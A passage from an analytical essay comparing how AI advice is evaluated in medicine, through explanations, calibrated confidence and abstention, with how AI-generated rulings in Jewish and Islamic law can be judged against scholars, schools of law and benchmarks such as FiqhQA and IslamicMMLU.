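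A much broader survey is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. In studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gains over people working alone were larger in studies where the AI gave explanations. Explanations may help people judge the advice, or they may only make people defer to an AI that is better at the task, as they did in the melanoma experiment with the public. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons between studies cannot establish causes.

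### Confidence and abstention

A confidence score might be more useful than an explanation to doctors deciding when to doubt a model. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in about 80 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 80 per cent. Doctors could then spend more time on the cases where confidence is low.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes an experiment in which 30 pharmacists checked medicines with AI help. Bad advice made those who used an opaque system less accurate. A system that showed its uncertainty protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve the wrong medicine, and sped up their decisions. But in the LSAT experiment, people who saw the probability of each answer did no better than those who saw the answer alone.

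The kind of number matters too. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses a study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing them how well it had done on similar past cases did, especially when it was confident but wrong. For example, a dermatologist might learn that the model has been right about only 12 of the last 20 pale moles.

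Developers can also let a model abstain when its uncertainty is high. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model classified 966 of 1,000 scans correctly. Withholding its 18 most uncertain answers caught 12 of its 34 mistakes. The other six withheld answers were right, so a radiologist reading those 18 scans would need to get at least seven right to improve the total.

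In the break-even example, suppose the opaque model withholds ten answers, including four of its ten mistakes. It then gives 84 right answers. If doctors correctly diagnose eight of the ten patients for whom it withheld an answer, the total is 92 without anyone reading an explanation. To do better, the interpretable model would again need a c − w of more than 5.

Letting a model abstain is less useful when it is uncertain about most cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model's accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68.3 to 85.2 per cent when it classified only the quarter it was most confident about. Experts would have to examine the other three-quarters. Even among the images it classified, the model missed about 39 per cent of the abnormal ones.

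Rules based on a model's confidence also miss mistakes the model is confident about. For example, a network that has learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia could be very confident about every asthmatic patient. If the model is interpretable, a developer may find that fault before any doctor uses it. This benefit doesn't depend on whether explanations help doctors with individual patients, and experiments that test explanations only on individual cases don't measure it.

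### A trial for one clinic

A clinic can't predict from published averages how its own staff will use a particular model. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that had tested whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends trials that compare predictions alone, predictions with explanations, and predictions with both explanations and uncertainty estimates. It also recommends recording when clinicians override the model and which groups of patients the model fails.

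A skin clinic choosing between an opaque and an interpretable model could randomly assign patients to three groups. Doctors would diagnose the first group without AI, the second using the opaque model, with calibrated confidence and the option to abstain, and the third using the interpretable model with its explanations. A fourth group, diagnosed using the opaque model with explanations added, would show whether the explanations themselves made a difference. The trial should use ordinary patients so that the models make mistakes at their normal rate, whereas many experiments use a set of cases in which the AI is wrong 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

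The clinic would also have to decide when doctors see the model's answer. Xu and colleagues found that doctors deferred more to a model with written explanations if they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones did little. Every group in the trial should use the order the clinic intends to keep.

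The main result would be the share of patients for whom the doctor's final decision was right, according to a biopsy or, for moles left in place, a later check. That decision should include treatment as well as diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that when radiology residents had graded a breast scan correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. The clinic should also decide in advance how many unnecessary biopsies it would accept to avoid one missed melanoma, since two models with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes.

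The trial would need about 1,350 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 93 per cent correct decisions. Because each doctor sees many patients, the actual number would need to be somewhat higher. In a group of 1,350, the opaque model would make about 135 mistakes and the interpretable one about 175, which is enough to distinguish doctors who correct a fifth of a model's mistakes from doctors who correct a third.

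## What accuracy means for a religious ruling

No later event can show whether the posek was right to permit the stew, so scholars can check the ruling's accuracy only against other rulings and the arguments for it.

Some of the facts behind a ruling can be checked. A cook can measure the milk, and a doctor can find out whether fasting harmed a patient with diabetes. But no medical test can settle how much harm excuses a Muslim from fasting.

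### Whose answers are correct?

In August 2021 a reader asked Michael Abraham, the rabbi who later defended machine rulings, to imagine an AI trained on all the literature of Jewish law. It would answer every question with 99 per cent accuracy, and a few rabbis would glance over the results. It would pass any unusual question to a rabbi and learn from the ruling, so after some years few unusual questions would remain. The reader asked whether anyone else would still need to study to give rulings.

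Abraham objected that scholars dispute too many of the answers a network would have to learn from. He added that this would be a problem even if each question had one correct answer in principle, because nobody has an agreed list of those answers to train on. Copying a single posek wouldn't make study unnecessary either, because other scholars might rule differently.

Islamic law shows the difficulty clearly because its disagreements are between known schools of law. Sunni Muslims regard all four of their main schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, as valid. *Sacred or Synthetic* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Muhammad once held such a prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools treat this as a privilege of the Prophet and do not prescribe the prayer for anyone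 else. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe it, arguing that a claim of special privilege needs evidence.

Suppose a developer trains a model on Hanafi and Shafi'i answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The schools agree on 80 of them and disagree on the other 20. Two-thirds of the training answers come from Hanafi sources, and nothing in the data shows which school an answer follows. On a disputed question, the loss is lowest when the model gives the Hanafi answer a probability of two-thirds. More training can't bring the average loss on these questions below 0.64, and the model's most likely answer is always the Hanafi one. The table compares this model with two others, assuming that all three have learned everything else perfectly.

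| Model | Agreement with Hanafi rulings | Agreement with Shafi'i rulings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both schools, school not stated | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Chooses at random on disputed questions | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained on both schools, school stated | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two models have the same average, but a Hanafi could rely completely on one, while the other would give followers of both schools a mixture of Hanafi and Shafi'i rulings. An expert Hanafi scholar would also score only 80 per cent against Shafi'i rulings without making a mistake. When dermatologists disagree about a mole, a majority vote can remove some of their errors because the mole is either malignant or not, but a vote between schools of law would only mark a valid ruling as an error.

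Once the school is stated, an accurate ruling is one that agrees with that school, provided the school has a settled position on the question. Stating the community helps similarly in Jewish law, since communities differ on whether to eat matzah that has touched liquid during Passover. Michael Broyde reports in *AI and Jewish Law* that ChatGPT gave different answers to a user who claimed to be Hasidic and one who claimed to belong to a Middle Eastern community, as it should.

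### Where agreement is a fair test

In an essay for Mosaic, Moshe Koppel distinguishes four kinds of question in Jewish law, which help to show how far agreement with scholars can measure accuracy.

| Kind of question | Example | What a model's agreement with scholars shows |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in reference books | The blessing over blueberries | It knows the accepted rule |
| Standard case for a local rabbi | Milk spilled into a meat stew | It can apply a known rule to the facts |
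| Depends on personal circumstances | When a couple may be exempt from limits on marital relations | Little, unless the scholars knew the couple |
| New and widely important | Digital devices on the Sabbath | Which scholars it resembles |

Authorities disagree about some rulings of even the simplest kind. Mann (2026) asked three AI models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one accepted answer, but they gave different answers where authorities disagree. The test was very small, though a larger one could easily separate settled questions from disputed ones in the same way.

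Where personal circumstances matter, the same question can have different right answers. *AI and Jewish Law* cites Rabbi David Cohen's view that a ruling must be correct for the person who asked. In a time of need, a posek may rely on a minority opinion he could not otherwise use. Broyde thinks this describes Jewish law as rabbis practise it. A test with one answer per question would mark such a lenient ruling wrong, unless the question also described the need.

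Koppel expects AI to set out the possible rulings on these questions, and the facts each depends on, without deciding between them. Abraham thinks human rabbis should often do much the same, presenting the options and their drawbacks so that the questioner can choose. Scholars could grade a list of options more easily than a decision, because they may agree that a list omits a recognised opinion even when they disagree about which opinion to follow.

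For new questions, agreement means very little. Koppel's example is a 2013 ruling by Rabbi Asher Weiss on electronic devices and the Sabbath. One question was about a trick light switch, which removes an obstacle so that another mechanism can turn on the light. The other was whether people may walk down a street where their movement will trigger sensors that change traffic lights or switch on lamps.

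The Talmud treats two indirect acts on the Sabbath differently. It forbids winnowing, in which a person throws grain into the air and the wind separates the chaff. But it lets people put containers of water in the path of a fire, so that the heat bursts them and the water puts the fire out. Some commentators explain that people normally winnow by this indirect method but put out fires directly. Others point out that the wind's effect is immediate and certain, while the water's is neither.

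Weiss forbade the switch because its effect is immediate and certain. He permitted people to walk past the sensors because the effect is unintended and indirect, though he preferred them to avoid doing so. A model that answered "forbidden" to both questions, or "permitted" to both, would agree with Weiss on one of the two. Koppel thinks that permitting trick switches could make a joke of the Sabbath, while a strict rule on sensors could eventually stop observant Jews from going out. The value of Weiss's ruling lies largely in the principle that separates the two cases, which an agreement score does not measure.

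Koppel expects that rabbis will try several approaches to such technology and that the best adapted will survive. Survival would be a kind of outcome to judge rulings against, but it could take generations. It would also show which rulings communities had accepted, and they might accept one because it was convenient or its author was famous.

### Rabbi Dicta

Koppel's laboratory, Dicta, has built a system that answers questions of Jewish law. In *Saving Torah Lishma*, Koppel recalls that the project began after the language model GPT-2 appeared. The team wanted to combine such a model with Dicta's digital library to get reliable answers without invented sources.

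His Mosaic essay describes the method, which was then at the prototype stage. The program searches the library for relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the question. The search is difficult because a question and the texts that answer it can use different words. Someone who asks about making instant oatmeal on the Sabbath will probably use the word "oatmeal", but the relevant texts discuss *gibul*, the forbidden act of mixing or kneading. The program therefore has to identify the legal principle, turn it into search terms, and look in authoritative books that are likely to discuss similar cases.

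Koppel suggests using citations to find authoritative books. If later scholars often cite a text on a topic, he treats this as a sign of consensus across generations. Developers could use the same measure to build an answer key without asking a panel of rabbis. But the key would favour opinions that became popular, so a posek who relied on a neglected opinion would score badly.

The system Abraham knows as Rabbi Dicta appears to have come out of this work. He describes it as an automatic posek that writes in fine rabbinic Aramaic and calls its results quite impressive, though he gives no score. Koppel also reports that the system worked better than expected, but says that "Rabbis wanted sources, not answers". A rabbi who is given a source can read it and decide whether it supports the ruling, instead of having to take the answer on trust.

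### A question with no precedent

Broyde, a law professor and former director of an American rabbinical court, tested ChatGPT 4.0 in 2023 on a question that rabbis had hardly discussed. He asked whether a kohen (a man of priestly descent) in a same-sex marriage may perform the priestly blessing in synagogue. Broyde had concluded in an article that Jewish law permits it, although exceptional circumstances could justify forbidding it.

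Broyde had ChatGPT translate the rabbinic texts from his article one at a time, none of which dealt with the question directly. He then asked it for an answer of about 500 words. Its first answer was that the man might technically be allowed to give the blessing, since the texts generally let priests who have sinned do so. When he asked it to try again, the second answer added that the texts mainly disqualify priests for breaking rules specific to priests, whereas the ban on sexual relations between men applies to all Jewish men. Broyde thought this answer was better than the first, but that a later, much longer essay was worse. He also asked for the strongest case against permitting the blessing, and thought the response was well argued.

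A colleague, Paul Wolpe, asked ChatGPT the same question without giving it the texts. Broyde judged the result almost worthless as Jewish law, because it cited no sources and had little legal content. Supplying the texts therefore made a large difference, but Broyde had selected them. A friend pointed out to him that choosing a few relevant sources from an enormous literature was much of the work, and that what remained was closer to reading comprehension. Dicta is trying to automate the harder part, choosing the sources, with its search program.

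Broyde was also the only grader, and knew that a machine had written the answers. When a website specialising in Jewish law said that the man could not give the blessing, Broyde called the answer plainly wrong and referred readers to his own article. The website gave as its reason that a priest may not marry a divorced woman or a convert, but didn't explain how this rule applied. Someone who had never read Broyde's article could notice that gap. If the website had just said "forbidden", that reader would have known only that it disagreed with Broyde.

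### Benchmarks in Islamic law

Researchers have tested language models on Islamic law far more systematically. The three benchmarks below score models by how closely their answers agree with legal texts. The benchmarks handle disagreement between schools mainly by naming the school or the book in the question.

| Benchmark | Date | Material | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA | August 2025 | 960 question-and-answer pairs, four Sunni schools | GPT-4o, 46% fully correct in English and 28% in Arabic |
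| IslamicLegalBench | February 2026 | 718 questions, seven Sunni and Shia schools | GPT-5, 67.65% |
| IslamicMMLU, law section | March 2026 | 3,200 multiple-choice questions, four Sunni schools | Gemini 3 Flash, 89.1% |

The rising scores don't measure progress, because the tests differ so much. For instance, a model that guessed every answer on IslamicMMLU would score 25 per cent.

To build FiqhQA, Atif and colleagues wrote 120 questions in Arabic and English, based on rulings on worship, marriage and divorce in a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. Each question has an answer from every school. In English, GPT-4o did best on the Hanafi school, with 56 per cent of its answers fully correct, and worst on the Maliki, with 37 per cent. Atif and colleagues suspect that more Hanafi material is available online, which would skew the results as unequal training data does in the example above.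 GPT-4o also helped to write the questions and answers and scored the results, so the test may have favoured it.

Atif and colleagues also told models to reply "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. On a sample of the Arabic questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90 per cent and was right about most of the rest. GPT-4o answered every English question in the sample and got about 45 per cent wrong. A cautious model could pass the questions it declined to a mufti, but if it declined 90 per cent of them, it would save the mufti little work.

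*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) draws on 38 legal books written over 1,200 years. Its 13 tasks range from naming a book's author to explaining the reason behind a rule and applying it to a new case. GPT-5's overall score of 67.65 per cent is the plain average of its task scores, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 77 per cent, but that figure would depend heavily on the largest task, deciding whether a given book discusses a given concept.

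The results for individual tasks are more informative than either average. GPT-5 scored 78 per cent on explaining the reasons behind rules but only 47 per cent on listing the exact conditions that a text sets. By the same kind of average, 21 per cent of its answers contained a mistake or invented details.

Elmahjub and colleagues also included 51 questions with false assumptions. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required for a sale paid for in advance. He required six, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. The weakest model accepted 86 per cent of the false assumptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 8 per cent.

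Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, argue that marking answers right or wrong is not enough for Islamic law. Besides the 3,200 scored questions, they wrote 800 that don't name a school of law and have four correct options, one for each school. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school's answer almost equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 per cent of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues treat an even spread as a sign that a model is unbiased. But a model with an even spread would be little help to a Maliki who didn't mention their school, because three-quarters of its answers would follow a different one.

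None of these papers tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading public models in late 2026. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Gemini 3 series in IslamicMMLU; GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in IslamicLegalBench; and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in FiqhQA. Newer models may well score higher, but even a perfect score would only mean that a model had reproduced the rulings in the chosen books.

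### ChatGPT and fourteen fatwas on yoga

*Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jana, 2026) compares AI answers with human fatwas on yoga, which many scholars distrust because of its origins in Hindu worship. By Jana's count, eight of 14 published fatwas forbid yoga altogether and six permit it as physical exercise without religious elements. In June 2025, Jana asked GPT-4o what each scholar or institution had ruled and marked only whether its verdict matched the published one.

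GPT-4o matched six of the 14 rulings on yoga, while a program that always answered "forbidden" would have matched eight. Jana found that all eight of GPT-4o's errors made a ruling more permissive than it was. In three cases GPT-4o failed to find a fatwa and guessed that the scholar or institution would permit yoga. In another it linked to a video of the scholar forbidding yoga but reported the opposite.

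These questions have right answers because anyone can look up what an institution published. They test whether a model can report a ruling, which is much easier than deciding whether Muslims may practise yoga. The 14 fatwas split eight to six on that question.

Some of Jana's marks are also doubtful. In Jana's summary, the website IslamWeb says that yoga without its religious elements may be permissible but is not recommended. Jana still marked GPT-4o wrong for reporting that such yoga is permissible. The summary of an Egyptian fatwa says that the physical movements don't in themselves violate Islamic law, though it forbids using the name "yoga". If both answers counted as correct, the score would rise to eight out of 14. Reducing a ruling to "permitted" or "forbidden" can leave out conditions that are part of the ruling.

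### Do reasons matter more when there is no outcome?

A model's inability to explain itself seems to matter more in religious law than in medicine. When a model disagrees with a panel of doctors about a mole, a biopsy can show that the model was right. But if a model permitted something that a whole panel of scholars forbade, the scholars would mark a bare "permitted" as an error, and nothing that happened later could correct the mark. If the model cited a text they had overlooked, they could read it and change their minds. Without giving reasons, it could never show that it understood the law better than the people grading it.

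The accepted rule requires people to be under one roof to form a minyan, the quorum for communal prayer. Abraham thinks people in different countries can form one on a Zoom call, because for them the call is a place. He expects a posek who has never experienced such a gathering to reject the idea without considering it. A test based on the accepted rule would also mark Abraham wrong, and only the argument about what counts as a place could persuade anyone that he is right.

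Blind grading would answer part of this objection. Researchers could mix a model's rulings with those of respected scholars, remove the names, and ask other scholars to grade them all. Prejudice against machines could not then explain any low marks the model received. Elmahjub and colleagues had two experts in Islamic law independently grade 140 answers. The experts' agreement was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they were comparing the answers with a reference text, and would probably agree less about new questions with no such text.

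Scholars who grade rulings blind can mark a bare verdict only by whether they agree with it. If they also see the argument, they can judge whether the sources are real, the comparisons are sound and the conclusion follows, and they might give a high mark to a ruling they would not have made themselves. A useful blind test on new questions would therefore need a model that gives reasons.

Judgemental bootstrapping could still let a model that gives no reasons improve on a posek. Suppose a busy posek answers 1,000 kitchen questions quickly, then carefully reconsiders a sample and changes 10 per cent of those answers. If the mistakes in the quick answers followed no pattern, a model trained on them might match the careful answers 95 per cent of the time. By the posek's own standard, the model would be more accurate than the quick answers, though it would still copy any misunderstanding the posek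 had of the law.

Abraham's main reply is that the machine only imitates human judgement. If it rules as a good posek would have ruled, the posek's reasons support the ruling, even if the machine cannot state them. This is convincing for questions like those on which the model has already matched the posek. With a new question, nobody knows what the posek would have said until the posek answers. Grok had many of Weiss's responsa when it tried to predict a ruling on therapeutic dogs, but it still got his approach wrong. The reply also works only if everyone agrees which posek the machine should imitate, a difficulty Abraham himself had raised in 2021.

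Reasons are also weaker evidence than they may seem. ChatGPT gave Broyde respectable arguments both for and against the priest's blessing, so if the question has a right answer, at least one of those arguments supported the wrong one. GPT-5's results suggest that a model may explain a principle fluently but get its exact conditions wrong. A posek has to check the model's claims against the sources.

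Such a check doesn't require a faithful explanation. If the cited law is real and applies to the case, the ruling is well justified, whatever happened inside the network. So opacity is a bigger problem in religious law mainly when a model gives only verdicts. A language model can be just as opaque and still give scholars an argument to examine. In *The Robot Rabbi*, Brand found that ChatGPT-5 declined to give binding rulings but offered to gather sources and set out the competing opinions, which is close to what the rabbis wanted from Dicta.

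The reasons for a ruling can also show how firm it is. Islamic law distinguishes certain conclusions from those that are only probable, and *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* proposes using such distinctions to evaluate AI. A questioner who hears only "forbidden" can't tell whether all schools agree or the ruling depends on a disputed comparison.

All this matters least for everyday questions. If the law on spilled milk is settled and a model has matched competent rabbis on thousands of varied kitchen cases, the cook has good reason to believe its answer of "permitted". A posek could supply the rule afterwards if anyone asked. An unexplained verdict on a trick light switch would have no comparable record to support it, because each new kind of device raises a different question.

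### Medical fields without a biopsy

Some branches of medicine also rely on expert opinion as the reference standard. Psychiatrists diagnose depression from a patient's symptoms, history and behaviour, and no routine blood test or scan can confirm the diagnosis. Goldberg's formulas for telling psychosis from neurosis were likewise tested against other clinicians' diagnoses. Comparing a model's diagnoses with psychiatrists' therefore measures its agreement with experts, much as comparing its rulings with those of a school of law does.

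But psychiatric patients have later outcomes that can be measured, such as whether their symptoms improve with treatment, whether they relapse and whether they need hospital care. A trial could find that patients do better when doctors use an opaque model to choose their treatment, even if nobody can prove that its diagnoses were correct. The family that ate the stew has no comparable outcome to measure, so a posek who doubts a model's ruling has to go back to the texts.
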